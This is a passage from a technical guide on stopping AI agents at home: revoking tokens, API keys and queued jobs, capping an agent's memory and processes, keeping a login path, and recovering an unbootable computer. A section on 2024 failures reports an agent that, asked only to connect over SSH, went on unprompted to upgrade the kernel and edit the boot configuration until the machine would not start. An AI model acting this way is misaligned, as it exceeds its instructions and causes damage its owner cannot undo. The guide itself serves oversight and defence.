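RFC 7009 also relies on the client to request revocation, for example when a user logs out or uninstalls an app. A killed agent can't send that request, and an intruder with a copied token has no reason to. *OAuth 2.0 authorization using blockchain-based tokens* (2020) therefore calls the mechanism a "log out" function rather than revocation. That describes the request fairly, but Lodderstedt and colleagues also note that users may revoke grants and issuers may invalidate tokens in other ways.

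The owner can also revoke access without the token, from a page in her account settings with a name like "Third-party apps" or "Connected apps". *NEBULA* (2026), a proposed specification for refresh tokens, shows how an issuer can support this. Each refresh replaces the old token with a new one, and the issuer can revoke the whole series together, as a family. It can also use its own records to revoke a user's tokens without being given any of them.

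### Why a revoked token may keep working

Whether revocation takes effect immediately depends on how the service checks access tokens. Some tokens are references to a record held by the issuer, so the service has to check them with the issuer. One method, introspection, returns a field that shows whether the token is active. *Capability-Based Multi-Tenant Access Management in Crowdsourced Drone Services* (2025) lists its drawbacks: the service has to send a separate request for each token, and these requests can reveal the client's activity to the issuer.

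Other tokens are self-contained. They carry the permissions, an expiry time and the issuer's digital signature, so the service can check them without contacting the issuer. Revoking such a token doesn't change its expiry time or invalidate its signature, so the service keeps accepting it until it expires, unless the issuer has a separate way to notify the service.

If a self-contained token lasts L minutes and the owner revokes it r minutes after the provider issued it, it may keep working for another

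$$L - r$$

minutes. A 60-minute token revoked at minute 10 may work for 50 more. At one request per second, that is enough time for 3,000 requests. The owner rarely knows when the provider issued the latest token, so she should allow the full 60 minutes from the revocation, plus a few for servers that learn of it late. The calculation also assumes that she has revoked the refresh token. If she hasn't, the agent can get a new access token when this one expires, and the access has no fixed end.

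Those 50 minutes matter if the agent runs in the cloud or an intruder has copied the token, because either could still use it. If the only copy is on a computer that is now switched off, nobody can use it.

The owner can sometimes cut off an agent's access before its token expires. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that an agent with a valid token may still lack authority for a particular request. For example, a file service may accept the token and then check whether the account is allowed to open the document. If the agent has its own account there, unsharing the owner's folder with that account may block it.

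Another approach voids many tokens at once. *Reducing Usefulness of Stolen Credentials in SSO Contexts* (2024) proposes putting a version number in each login token that a company stores in its employees' browsers. The employee's record holds the current number, and raising it makes every earlier token fail at the next login. A "sign out everywhere" button could work similarly, but the service would still have to check the record.

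Companies also have the problem of tokens that outlast a shutdown. Okta, which sells login and access software to businesses, describes a manual "kill switch" for AI agents on its support page. An administrator disables the agent's record, the linked application and the authorization server, which prevents the agent from getting new tokens. But, according to Okta, "Existing tokens remain valid until expiry unless administrators explicitly revoke them."

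In a March 2026 announcement, Okta promised that it could "instantly revoke all access tokens" when an agent misbehaved. The support page is undated, so it may describe a different feature or stage of development. In September, SC Media's *Okta enhances AI agent security with new platform features and Blueprint Alliance* reported that a planned kill switch would revoke active tokens and end sessions upon deactivation. A "Disable" button on a consumer site may also block only new tokens, so the owner may need to find a separate option to revoke access or end sessions.

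### Keys, logged-in browsers and app passwords

Some remote access uses credentials other than OAuth tokens. An API key is a string that identifies a program to a service, and it often doesn't expire. A browser session depends on a cookie, which is data the browser stores after a login and sends with later requests. SSH keys come in pairs, with the private key on the user's computer and the public key on the server. An app password is an extra password that some providers generate for older programs, such as mail clients that can't use OAuth.

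| Grant | How to withdraw it | What may survive | How to confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth grant | Remove the app on the provider's connected-apps page | An access token, until it expires | The app is gone from the list, and an old token gets error 401 |
| API key | Delete it in the service's developer or billing settings | Other keys the agent created; jobs already submitted | The "last used" time stops changing, or the old key gets an error |
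| Browser session | Sign out all devices in the service's security settings | Sessions at other sites; a connected app | The device list shows only the device she is using |
| SSH key | Delete the public half from the server's `authorized_keys` file or the site's key list | Connections already open; other keys the agent added | A new login with the old key gets "Permission denied (publickey)" |
| App password | Delete it on the provider's security page | A mail connection already open | A new login with it fails |

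An error is evidence of revocation only if it shows that the service rejected the credential. A timeout may just mean that the network is down.

Browser sessions are easy to overlook. South notes that agents that operate a browser or the screen bypass the controls that services place on programs. Such an agent looks like the owner to the service, so it may be missing from the connected-apps list even though it can do anything she can do on the site. She should sign out of every site that was open in the agent's browser.

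The agent may also have used one credential to obtain others. *ResidualAuth* (2026) notes that RFC 8693, the OAuth standard for exchanging one token for another, doesn't require a lasting link between the two. Revoking the first token may therefore leave the second working. In HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores and issues credentials, revoking a parent token normally revokes its child tokens too, though Vault also supports "orphan" tokens, which have no parent. At most services, the owner can sort keys and connected apps by date and remove any unfamiliar ones added after she installed the agent.

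### Deleting a key from the computer doesn't revoke it

Deleting a file that contains an API key doesn't revoke the key. The service will still accept any other copy. There may be many copies in backups, the terminal's command history, logs, or the conversation that the harness sent to a cloud model. Deleting a browser's cookies has the same limitation, because someone who copied a cookie beforehand may still be able to use it.

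Deleting the file before revoking the key it holds can make revocation harder. Services often identify a key by its last few characters, and without the file she may not know which of five keys the agent had. RFC 7009 requires the client to send the token itself, so a harness that has lost its token can't send the issuer a valid revocation request. She should revoke the key at the service first, then delete the local copy so that nobody mistakes it for a working key.

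Changing her main password isn't a reliable substitute either, because only some providers cancel all tokens, sessions and app passwords when the password changes.

Revoking access is easier if the agent never sees the key. In July 2026, Okta announced a gateway for companies that keeps the credentials for other services out of the agent's reach and gives it short-lived ones as needed. An administrator can revoke the agent's access at the gateway, which blocks new connections. A household can get part of this benefit by creating a separate key for each agent. It can then revoke one key without interrupting anything else, and check the service's records to see which agent used which key.

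### Revoking from a clean device, with email first

The owner should revoke the agent's access using a phone or another computer it has never run on, since her own computer may still be compromised.

A second device is safe to use only if it doesn't send the new secrets back to the computer. If the phone and the computer share a password manager or browser profile, the new password may sync to the computer as soon as it reconnects. Codes sent by text message can also appear there, through Messages on a Mac or Phone Link on Windows. She should keep the computer offline or sign it out of these services from the phone, and use an authenticator app or a physical security key where she can.

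The order matters most if the agent could read her email, because most services send their password-reset links there. Suppose she starts with an online shop. She changes the password, but an intruder with access to her mailbox requests a reset, opens the link and deletes the message. She is locked out of the shop and may not know why. A safer order is:

1. The mailbox. She changes the password and signs out all other devices. Then she checks the recovery address and phone number, forwarding rules, filters, people with delegated access, connected apps and app passwords. An intruder could use a changed recovery address to get back in, and a forwarding rule could keep sending out reset links after she has removed everyone else.
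2. Her password manager and her Apple, Google or Microsoft account, which may hold the keys to many others.
3. Banks, payment services, and shops that store her card.
4. Services that can create further access, such as code hosting, cloud servers and machines she reaches by SSH.
5. The remaining accounts, including the AI provider's API key, which someone could use at her expense.

If the mailbox's recovery address is another mailbox the agent could read, she starts with that one. If money is leaving her account, she phones the bank before doing anything else, because the bank can block a card or transfer without needing her email. If the agent runs in the cloud, she first stops it at the provider, as the emergency order requires.

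Revoking access doesn't retrieve what the agent has already read. *Exploring Privacy Implications in OAuth Deployments* (2021) notes that although a provider's revocation page can invalidate an ordinary app's tokens, the app may already have downloaded the data, and neither the provider nor the user can see what happens to it. If the agent read a document containing a password, the owner has to change that password too.

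### Queued work can outlast the token

An owner could cancel the agent's task, kill its process and revoke its token, and still see a new effect afterwards. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, a preprint from September, explain how. A household version of their example might go like this:

1. The agent reserves a hotel room through a travel site and leaves a job in the site's queue to charge the owner's card at midnight.
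2. The owner cancels the task, and the site confirms the cancellation.
3. She kills the agent on her computer and revokes its token.
4. At midnight, the site takes the job from its queue. It checked the token when it accepted the job and doesn't check again, so it charges the card.

Each stop did what it was supposed to do:

| Signal | What it shows | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| The cancellation succeeded | The service accepted or attempted the request | Work already under way, prepared actions, jobs passed to others |
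| The process ended | That process isn't running | Remote tasks, queues, schedules, credentials |
| The token is revoked | The issuer no longer considers that token valid | Other credentials derived from it, cached permission, jobs already accepted |

The travel site can't solve this by shutting down everything connected to the agent, because a second, independent permission may support the same remote worker, as in Zhu and Wang's example. If the owner's partner has also authorised the booking assistant, his bookings should continue. The owner's job may continue only after a fresh check shows that his permission independently covers that exact job, not merely that it is still valid.

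*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes similar leftover problems. Information the agent saved can remain after access to its source is lost, and a retry can repeat an action whose first outcome is unknown. For example, if a confirmation gets lost, even the sender may not know whether a message went out.

In Zhu and Wang's solution, the issuer first retires the permission so that nobody can obtain new authority from it. Each service that can carry out actions then installs what they call a fence, and from then on rejects any action based on the retired permission, including jobs it had already queued. The services also have to account for the actions they accepted before the fence and for any work passing between them. Otherwise, two services could both report empty queues while a message was on its way from one to the other.

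They tested this with a program that scheduled an action, acknowledged a cancellation, and then attempted the action anyway:

| Measures taken after scheduling | Cases | The late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cancellation, and the permission retired | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancellation, the permission retired, and a fence | 2 | Rejected in both |
| A fence, followed by a restart or an attempt by a process with outdated information | 2 | Rejected in both |

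These seven cases are part of a suite of 17, which also covers missing evidence, work in transit and invalid requests. All 17 ended as Zhu and Wang had specified. A separately written checking program agreed with every result and rejected all 44 records that Zhu and Wang had deliberately falsified.

### Stopped, not stopped, or cannot be determined

Zhu and Wang's system gives one of three verdicts. "Stopped" means that the retired permission can't cause any new effect at the services covered, though programs may still be running and earlier effects may remain. "Not stopped" means there is evidence that something is still active, such as a queued job. Proof of one active job is enough, even if the evidence about other services is incomplete. "Cannot be determined" means that evidence is missing or contradictory. A timeout or the agent's own assurance never changes either of the other verdicts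 to "stopped".

Six of the 17 cases ended as "stopped", three as "not stopped" and two as "cannot be determined". The other six compared cancellation alone or tested whether the system handled repeated and invalid requests correctly.

The results show that the design works in the situations Zhu and Wang chose, but not that any mail provider or bank behaves this way. The tests contacted no outside services, and the "effects" were harmless entries in a local record. Zhu and Wang also didn't measure how often work survives a killed process or a revoked token at real services, relying instead on formal arguments for those stops. Their proof that the system never wrongly reports "stopped" assumes two things a household lacks: a complete list of every service, queue and credential involved, and services that can install a fence.

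The owner can still use the three verdicts for each line of her paper inventory. An SSH key is "stopped" if the server rejects it, no old connection remains open and the agent left no scheduled job there. A mailbox with messages scheduled for tomorrow is "not stopped", whatever its connected-apps page shows, and she should cancel those messages. She can mark an access token "stopped" after it expires if she knows its lifetime and nothing can renew it, but she can't tell whether a queued job has stopped just by waiting.

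Many services will remain in the third category. Zhu and Wang's system must return "cannot be determined" if a service provides no list of pending jobs, no way to block them and no reliable expiry, because a service with a job waiting can look the same from outside as one without. The owner can then ask the service to confirm in writing that nothing is pending, block the card it would charge, and check the account again after the latest date for which the agent could have scheduled something.

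## Keeping a human able to log in when the computer is overloaded

To log someone in, the computer has to start several new processes, find memory for them and usually write a few files. A graphical desktop also needs memory on the graphics card. An agent that uses up any of these resources can therefore lock its owner out, even if it doesn't attack anything.

Memory is probably the most common cause. When it runs short, the operating system moves data that programs haven't used lately to the disk (swapping). A disk is much slower than memory, so once the desktop's data has been moved there, a single click can take a minute. If the process limit is the problem instead, every command in an open terminal fails with an error such as "fork: Resource temporarily unavailable", and new logins fail for the same reason. A full disk may send anyone who logs in straight back to the login screen, because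 the desktop can't create its session files. If a local model takes nearly all the graphics memory, the screen may freeze or go black while the rest of the computer works normally.

### How fast an agent can use up memory

In *AgentCgroup* (February 2026), Zheng, Yang and colleagues measured how much memory a coding agent uses. They ran Claude Code on 111 programming tasks with a model on a local graphics card, and on 33 of the same tasks with a cloud model. All 144 runs were on one machine with 128 GB of memory and no limits on the agent. They recorded memory use once a second.

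The harness itself used little, about 185 MB throughout. The commands it launched, mainly test suites and package installations, pushed the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB, and it then fell back. The most extreme run, on a medical imaging library, averaged 264 MB and peaked at 4,060 MB. Bursts lasted one or two seconds, and memory use grew by up to 3 GB a second. At that rate, a laptop with 6 GB free has

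$$\frac{6\ \text{GB}}{3\ \text{GB/s}} = 2\ \text{s}$$

before it runs out. Its owner would hardly have noticed the pointer stutter by then.

This is an extrapolation, since no run went much above 4 GB. Using up 6 GB would take a larger job or two such bursts at once, which is possible with two agents or with tests that run in parallel. The study covers only one harness and one benchmark, and it doesn't test an agent that operates a browser. The figures can't include the memory used by the model, because 185 MB is far too little to hold one.

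The owner can't judge the risk of overload from the task she gave the agent. Peak memory ranged from 197 MB to 4 GB across tasks, and the number of exchanges with the model was almost no help in predicting it. Memory use depended mainly on the command the agent ran. Checking a project's version history took about 14 MB, while running a test suite could take hundreds. In most runs the agent also repeated the same test command at least three times in a row, and in the worst case the repeats left 502 MB unreleased. A memory limit that leaves ample room for the first attempt may therefore be too low for later ones.

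### Soft and hard memory limits

Linux can limit the memory used by a control group, and so by everything in the agent's service. The Linux kernel documentation's *Control Group v2* describes two such limits. Above the soft limit, `memory.high`, the kernel slows the agent's processes and reclaims memory from them but doesn't kill any, and in extreme conditions usage can still rise further. At the hard limit, `memory.max`, the kernel first tries to reclaim memory, and if that fails, its out-of-memory killer ends a process inside the group. Reaching this limit doesn't cause it to kill processes outside the group, such as the owner's desktop.

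An agent stuck above its soft limit may run very slowly for hours while holding a lock that other programs need. Zheng and colleagues add that the kernel can't distinguish the harness from the test suite, so both slow down. The hard limit kills a command partway through, which can leave half-finished files, as any kill can. By default, it may also kill only one of several processes. The line `OOMPolicy=kill` in the service file makes the kernel kill the whole group. If the file also contains `Restart=always`, systemd then restarts the agent, so restarts still need to be disabled even with a memory limit.

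The hard limit doesn't count swap, so an agent that reaches it can still fill the swap space that all programs share, unless the owner limits swap as well.

The systemd manual page *systemd.resource-control(5)* recommends the soft limit as the main control and the hard limit as "the last line of defense". That advice suits a server that somebody is watching. On a home computer, where nobody watches the agent overnight, I would expect the hard limit to be needed more often.

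### Limits for a 16 GB laptop

To choose the numbers, the owner starts from what she needs for herself:

| Use of memory | Cloud model | Local model |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system and built-in graphics | 2 GB | 2 GB |
| Desktop and browser | 5 GB | 5 GB |
| Model server | – | 5 GB |
| Agent, hard limit | 6 GB | 2 GB |
| Left free | 3 GB | 2 GB |

Measurements are available only for the agent's share. The largest memory peak that Zheng and colleagues recorded, plus the most memory left over from repeated tests, comes to about 4.6 GB, so a soft limit of 5 GB and a hard limit of 6 GB would have let all their runs finish. With a local model on the same laptop, 2 GB for the agent is enough for most jobs, but at that limit the kernel would have killed the imaging library's tests. The other rows are guesses, and she should replace them with what her own system monitor shows on a normal day.

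For the service `ai-harness` and a cloud model, on a laptop with eight processor cores:

```
sudo systemctl set-property ai-harness.service MemoryHigh=5G \
  MemoryMax=6G MemorySwapMax=1G TasksMax=512 CPUQuota=400%
systemctl show ai-harness.service -p MemoryHigh -p MemoryMax -p TasksMax
```

The limits take effect immediately and survive a reboot. Root owns the files that store them, so an agent in its own account can't raise them, but one that runs as a user service under the owner's account can. If the agent works in a login session, the owner sets the same limits on `user-1001.slice`. A local model server needs its own limit because it is a separate service. After a week of normal work, `memory.peak` and `pids.peak` in the service's control group show its peak memory use and peak number of processes since it started. These figures are a better basis for the limits than any table.

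Windows and macOS have no ordinary setting that caps the memory of one account. A Windows job object can do it, but the harness has to create one. The practical alternative is a virtual machine, which can't use more memory than its settings allow. For the Windows Subsystem for Linux, the settings are in a file called `.wslconfig` in the owner's profile:

```
[wsl2]
memory=6GB
swap=1GB
processors=4
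```

The limits in `.wslconfig` take effect when WSL restarts after `wsl --shutdown`. By default, programs inside WSL can write to the owner's Windows files, including `.wslconfig`, so the limits protect against accidents but not against an intruder.

### Processes, processor time and disk space

A program that starts copies of itself grows much faster than anyone can type. If the number of processes doubles every 0.1 seconds, then after 1.5 seconds one process has become

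$$2^{1.5/0.1} = 2^{15} = 32{,}768$$

With `TasksMax=512`, the growth stops after 0.9 seconds, at the ninth doubling. The kernel then blocks new processes for the agent, but the owner can still start her own. Once the agent reaches the limit, its legitimate commands fail too. The setting counts every thread separately, so an agent that operates a browser may need a limit of 2,000 or more. Zheng and colleagues didn't report process counts, and 512 is only a starting point.

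Processor time matters less for most agents. In Zheng and colleagues' runs, the average load was 13% of a single core with the cloud model and 8% with the local one. A model that runs on the processor, however, can keep every core busy. systemd's `CPUWeight=` setting lowers a service's priority without slowing it when the processor has time to spare, but the weight only counts against other services in the same group. By default, system services as a group get the same share as all logged-in users together, as the example in *systemd.resource-control(5)* shows. If the agent is the only busy system service, it can therefore take half the processor however low its weight. `CPUQuota=400%` instead limits it to the equivalent of four cores, even when the others are idle.

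A full disk takes longer to develop. An agent that writes 500 MB a second, roughly what a cheap solid-state drive can sustain, fills 50 GB in 100 seconds. A quota prevents this by capping what one account can store:

- On Linux, the `setquota` command sets a quota for `aiagent`, after the owner has turned quotas on for the file system. The ext4 file system also normally keeps 5% of its space for root, which is 25 GB on a 500 GB disk.
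- On a Mac, Disk Utility can create a separate volume with a maximum size for the agent's work folder.
- On Windows, the Quota tab in a drive's Properties sets limits for each account. The owner has to tick the option that denies space to users who exceed them, because otherwise Windows only records the excess.

A quota that is too small can make the agent fail halfway through writing a file. A quota also doesn't cover what other programs write because of the agent, such as a system log full of its errors. If the disk fills up anyway, the owner should kill the agent before deleting anything, because Linux and macOS don't free a deleted file's space while a process still has the file open. Some file systems, including Apple's APFS, need a little free space even to delete a file, which is a good reason to keep the disk from filling completely.

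Graphics memory is the hardest to limit. The Linux kernel documentation describes a limit called `dmem.max`, but it works only if the graphics driver supports it, and the example given is for an Intel driver. It is simpler to choose a model that leaves a gigabyte or two of the card's memory free. On a desktop computer with two graphics processors, the user can also plug the monitor into the one the model doesn't use.

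### The memory Linux keeps for administrators

Linux reserves a small amount of memory so that an administrator can log in and kill a process. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Documentation for /proc/sys/vm/*, the reserve is 3% of free memory or 8 MB, whichever is less. sysctl-explorer's *admin_reserve_kbytes* bases this figure on the memory needed for a login program, a shell, and a tool such as `top`. The reserve is too small for a graphical desktop.

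The reserve is also weaker than it sounds. By default, Linux grants programs more memory than it has, because most never use all they request. By the time they do use it, Linux has already granted the memory and the computer is swapping. A stricter mode avoids this by refusing requests it can't meet, but it makes some ordinary programs fail, and recovery then needs a few hundred megabytes, according to the original patch note on LKML, the kernel developers' mailing list. For most owners, the 3 GB that the agent's limits leave free is a far better reserve.

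### How out-of-memory killers choose a victim

When the whole computer runs out of memory, and not only the agent's group, the Linux kernel picks one process to kill. It gives each process a score, roughly

$$\text{memory used} + \frac{a}{1000} \times \text{total memory}$$

where a is an adjustment between −1000 and +1000, and it kills the process with the highest score. Two things can turn this against the desktop. The kernel compares single processes, so an agent whose tests run as eight processes of 700 MB each counts as eight small programs, although together they use 5.6 GB. And recent versions of systemd usually start desktop programs with an adjustment of +200, which adds 3.2 GB to their scores on a 16 GB computer. A browser process using 1.5 GB then scores 4.7, each of the agent's processes scores 0.7, and the kernel kills the browser. The line `OOMScoreAdjust=500` in the agent's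 service file adds 8 GB to the score of each of its processes and so reverses the order.

The kernel starts killing processes only when it can't free any more memory, and by then the computer may have been unusable for minutes. Many Linux desktops also run systemd-oomd, an ordinary program that tries to act earlier. According to its manual page, *systemd-oomd.service(8)*, it monitors how much time processes lose waiting for memory and how full the swap space is. When a limit is exceeded, it chooses a control group and kills every process in it. It can choose only among the groups below those it is set to monitor. If a distribution has it monitor the owner's session for memory pressure but not the system services, it may close her browser while the agent's service keeps running. `oomctl` lists the groups it monitors.

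Ubuntu turned systemd-oomd on by default in version 22.04, and users soon complained. In the bug report *systemd-oomd frequently kills firefox and visual studio code*, Nolan (2022) posted a log entry from a 16 GB machine showing that systemd-oomd had killed Firefox because memory and swap were both just over 90% full. In the same report, John S (2022), who had 32 GB, said he had lost his whole session at least 15 times and needed more than a week to find out why. He used i3, a minimal desktop that probably kept all his programs in one group. The manual page warns about this arrangement, and GNOME and KDE largely avoid it.

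Ubuntu's developers disagreed about whether this was a fault. In the ubuntu-devel mailing list's *systemd-oomd issues on desktop* (2022), one of them answered that killing a program before the system slows down was "the whole point". Bacher (2022) replied that users saw a browser close without warning on a machine that had worked for years. Launchpad's *systemd-oomd frequently kills firefox and visual studio code* (2022) records a fix that July, so the complaints describe an old version, but the owner must still choose between losing a program to an early kill and risking control of the computer by waiting. When an agent is running unattended, losing a program is usually better, and strict limits on the agent make that loss rarer.

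Neither killer replaces those limits. By default, systemd-oomd waits until the pressure has lasted 30 seconds, far longer than the bursts that Zheng and colleagues measured. It also needs swap to work well, because a computer without swap can lock up before systemd-oomd responds.

Zheng and colleagues built a faster controller. It puts each command in its own control group, and when memory runs short, the kernel slows or freezes the less important commands instead of killing them. They replayed three recorded runs at once, which together needed about 1,233 MB, on a system with 1,100 MB available. All three finished with the controller, whereas the kernel killed one without it. They haven't yet tested it with live agents, and it needs kernel changes that were still under review.

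Windows has no direct counterpart to the Linux kernel's out-of-memory killer. When memory and the page file are both full, Windows refuses further requests for memory, and any program whose request fails may crash, including part of the desktop. When macOS runs out of memory, it shows a window prompting the user to force some applications to quit. A background agent may not appear there, so the user may have to look for it in Activity Monitor.

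### Ways in when the desktop stops responding

The owner should try the gentlest method first. Each one has requirements, and she has to arrange several of them in advance:

| Way in | What it needs | What it puts at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Text console (Linux) | A working keyboard, a little memory, room for a new process | Nothing by itself |
| Remote login from a second device | SSH turned on beforehand; a working local network | Nothing by itself |
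| Ctrl+Alt+Del (Windows) | Enough memory to draw the screen | Nothing until she signs out or restarts |
| Magic SysRq keys (Linux) | A setting made beforehand; a kernel that still responds | From one program's unsaved work to everyone's |
| Holding down the power button | Only the hardware | All unsaved work, and data not yet on the disk |

On Linux, Ctrl+Alt+F3 usually opens a text console, which needs no graphics memory and works even if the desktop has crashed. The login program often times out after 60 seconds, so the owner may need several attempts if the computer is swapping heavily. After logging in, she runs the stop script.

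If the computer is only starting to slow down, it is worth opening a root shell with `sudo -i` at once. Commands such as `sudo` and `tee` each need a new process, but `echo` and `kill` are part of the shell. From a root shell that is already open, she can therefore stop the agent's service when the computer can't start any more programs:

```
echo 1 > /sys/fs/cgroup/system.slice/ai-harness.service/cgroup.kill
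```

Remote login over SSH is the best choice when the screen is black or the keyboard doesn't respond. The owner has to turn on SSH beforehand and try it once from her phone or another computer. It is called "Remote Login" on a Mac and "OpenSSH Server" in the Windows optional features. The connection depends on the home network, so an owner who wants to cut off the internet first should unplug the router's outside line and leave the Wi-Fi on. Because SSH adds another way to get into the computer, she should allow only the recovery account to use it and keep the router from forwarding outside connections to it.

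On Windows, Ctrl+Alt+Del opens a screen that ordinary programs can't intercept or imitate. From there she can open Task Manager, switch to the recovery account or sign out, although signing out doesn't stop services. Holding Ctrl while clicking the power icon on that screen brings up an emergency restart option, which discards all unsaved work. If only the picture has frozen, Windows+Ctrl+Shift+B restarts the graphics driver and leaves programs running. On a Mac, Option+Command+Esc opens a list of applications she can force to quit.

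### The Magic SysRq keys

The Linux kernel directly handles a set of emergency key combinations. According to the kernel documentation's *Linux Magic System Request Key Hacks*, the kernel responds to them whatever else it is doing, unless it has locked up completely. The owner holds Alt and presses SysRq (usually the Print Screen key), then a letter. On some keyboards she has to release SysRq before pressing the letter.

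| Letter | Effect |
|---|---|
| `r` | Takes the keyboard back from a crashed desktop |
| `f` | Runs the kernel's out-of-memory killer once |
| `e`, `i` | Asks every process except the first to exit, or kills them all |
| `s` | Writes waiting data to the disk |
| `u` | Makes the disks read-only |
| `b` | Restarts at once, without saving anything |

She should begin with `f`, which ends one program, chosen by the scoring described above. That may well be the browser, so she may have to repeat it. `e` and `i` end her own session along with the agent. They don't end the first process, which on these systems is systemd, so it can restart an agent with `Restart=always` a few seconds later. Before then, she has a moment to log in on a text console and run the stop script. If that fails too, `s`, `u` and `b` in that order restart the computer with much less risk to the disk than a power cut. The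 kernel prints a message when `s` and `u` have finished, but many systems hide it, so she should wait several seconds after each.

Many distributions allow only some of these keys. `cat /proc/sys/kernel/sysrq` prints a number, which is 1 if all of them work and 0 if none do. Any other number is a sum: 4 for control of the keyboard, 16 for `s`, 32 for `u`, 64 for `e`, `i` and `f`, and 128 for `b`. Ubuntu's usual value of 176 is 128 + 32 + 16, so `f` does nothing there. To allow every key in the table, the owner puts the line `kernel.sysrq=244` in a file such as `/etc/sysctl.d/90-sysrq.conf` and reboots. Anyone at the keyboard can then kill programs without logging in, possibly including the one that locks the screen. That risk seems acceptable in a home where visitors could already hold down the power button, but it may not be on a laptop that travels.

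### The power button

A short press of the power button only sends a request to the operating system, which may shut down, go to sleep or do nothing. Sleep is a poor way to stop an agent because the agent resumes when the computer wakes up. Holding the button for about ten seconds cuts the power without relying on software.

That makes it the one method that works in every case here, but also the most damaging. Programs lose their unsaved work, and files that the system was about to write may be incomplete or missing. Modern file systems usually keep their own structure intact, but they can't restore data that was never written to the disk. Cutting the power doesn't permanently disable anything, so when the owner turns the computer on again, she should keep it offline and finish the emergency order.

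### A login that needs only a keyboard

All of this is useless if the owner reaches the login prompt but can't log in. At least one administrator account, normally the recovery account, must accept a typed password that the computer can check without a network, online account, camera or voice assistant.

A Microsoft account doesn't quite meet this requirement. It normally works offline, but only with the last password saved on the computer. If the owner has just changed her password on her phone, as she should after a break-in, the offline computer may still accept only the old one. Windows can also hide the password option for Microsoft accounts and accept only a PIN, face or fingerprint. A local account with a password avoids both problems.

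On a Mac, the login window accepts a local account's password without a network, and after a restart it requires the password before it will accept a fingerprint. On Linux, the files in `/etc/pam.d` determine how people log in. Face recognition added there should be marked `sufficient`, which lets a password work instead. If it is marked `required`, nobody can log in when the camera fails.

When the owner tests the computer without its AI services, she should also disconnect the network and cover the camera before logging in to the recovery account. On Linux, she should then repeat the login on a text console, where the keyboard layout may differ and a key may type the wrong symbol for the password. A wired keyboard is worth keeping as a backup, because a wireless one may depend on software that isn't running yet. Anyone in the household who finds typing difficult and normally logs in by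 face or voice can enter the password with the built-in on-screen keyboard, and should try this before an emergency.

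## Starting and repairing the computer without the AI

A typed password only helps if the computer reaches the password prompt. An agent with administrator rights can change the files the computer needs to start, and if it then fails to start, the owner can't run the stop script or any other command. She has to repair it from a rescue environment, a minimal system on the disk or on external media that runs without the computer's normal software.

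### The boot chain

A computer starts in stages, and each stage loads the next:

1. The firmware, a small program on the main board, checks the hardware and chooses a disk or USB stick to start from. If a feature called Secure Boot is on, it also checks the digital signature of the next program and refuses one it doesn't trust.
2. The boot loader finds the operating system and loads its kernel. Most Linux systems use one called GRUB.
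3. The kernel takes control of the hardware, loads drivers and opens the main disk.
4. The service manager starts background services, including the network and any agent that runs as a service.
5. The login program asks for a password.

| Stage | A change that can break it | What the owner may see |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | A boot order that points to the wrong disk | "No bootable device" |
| Boot loader | A mistake in GRUB's configuration; deleted boot files | A `grub>` prompt, or an error before any logo |
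| Kernel | A faulty driver; a new kernel without a matching graphics driver | A crash or a black screen at every start |
| Services | A network service that requires a model server; a wrong line in Linux's list of disks, `/etc/fstab` | A long wait, or a text prompt asking for the root password |
| Login | Face recognition that has no password fallback | A login screen that rejects everyone |

A missing or broken model shouldn't by itself prevent a computer from starting, because the AI software loads late and little else should depend on it. The software that supports a local model is riskier, because these models often need a particular graphics driver, which can stop working after a Linux kernel upgrade. The greatest risk comes from an agent that uses administrator rights to try to fix an earlier stage of startup.

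### Two failures in 2024

Buck Shlegeris, CEO of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had an agent that let Anthropic's Claude run shell commands. In a post reproduced in Neowin's *Rogue AI goes Admin-mode, installs updates that the PC could never reboot*, he says he didn't know his desktop's network address, so he asked the agent to connect to the desktop over SSH, then walked away and forgot about it.

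Ten minutes later, the agent had found the desktop, logged in and carried on without being asked. It upgraded a batch of software, including the Linux kernel. When the desktop didn't use the new kernel, the agent edited the GRUB configuration. Shlegeris noticed while this was happening and "was amused enough to just let it continue". After that, the desktop no longer booted.

According to Neowin's summary, he asked for updates and routine maintenance, but his post mentions only the request to connect. The agent ran on his laptop, so killing it there would have prevented further changes to the desktop but not repaired it. It is also unclear from his post whether the new kernel or the edited configuration was at fault. If it was the kernel, he could probably have chosen the old one from GRUB's menu. Fixing a broken configuration may require booting from a USB stick.

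The other failure, which involved no AI agent, began on July 19, 2024, when CrowdStrike sent a faulty data file to its Falcon software. Part of Falcon runs as a driver that Windows loads early in startup. The driver crashed when it read the file, which crashed Windows on about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers crashed at every start before they could download the correction.

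Somebody then had to start each of these computers in safe mode or a recovery environment, delete the file and restart. This took a few minutes on a computer with an unencrypted disk. Encrypted disks often required a 48-digit recovery key first, and some administrators reported that their keys were on servers that had also crashed.

Safe mode helped in the CrowdStrike case because Windows doesn't load Falcon's driver in that mode. Linux's nearest equivalent might not have helped Shlegeris, because it can't start unless GRUB works.

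### Rescue options from least to most destructive

The owner needs a method that avoids the broken stage. Of the methods that do, she should try the least destructive first.

| Method | What starts | What it skips | What it needs | What it erases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe mode | The installed system with basic drivers and few services | Most added drivers, services and login items | A working boot loader and kernel | Nothing |
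| Rescue environment on the disk | A separate small system | The installed system, including the AI stack | An intact recovery partition; often the recovery key | Nothing, until she chooses a tool that does |
| External media | A system on a USB stick | Everything on the internal disk | A stick made in advance, or a second computer to make one | Nothing, until she chooses a tool that does |
| Rollback | The installed system in an earlier state | Changes made since then | A snapshot from before the fault | Later changes, sometimes including documents |
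| Reinstallation | A new copy of the operating system | The old copy | Installation files from the disk, a stick or the network | Anything from system files to the whole disk |

The AI stack can't run when the computer is started from a rescue environment or a clean USB stick, because the installed operating system hasn't started. Safe mode starts part of that system, so the owner has to check whether the agent is running. Rolling back the system can bring back an agent she had disabled, and some kinds of reinstallation leave the agent in place. She should keep the computer offline throughout, unless the recovery tool needs a network.

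### Safe mode and Windows RE

*Windows Recovery Environment (Windows RE)*, a Microsoft technical guide for manufacturers, recommends putting this rescue environment on its own partition so that it can start even when BitLocker, Windows' disk encryption, has locked the main partition.

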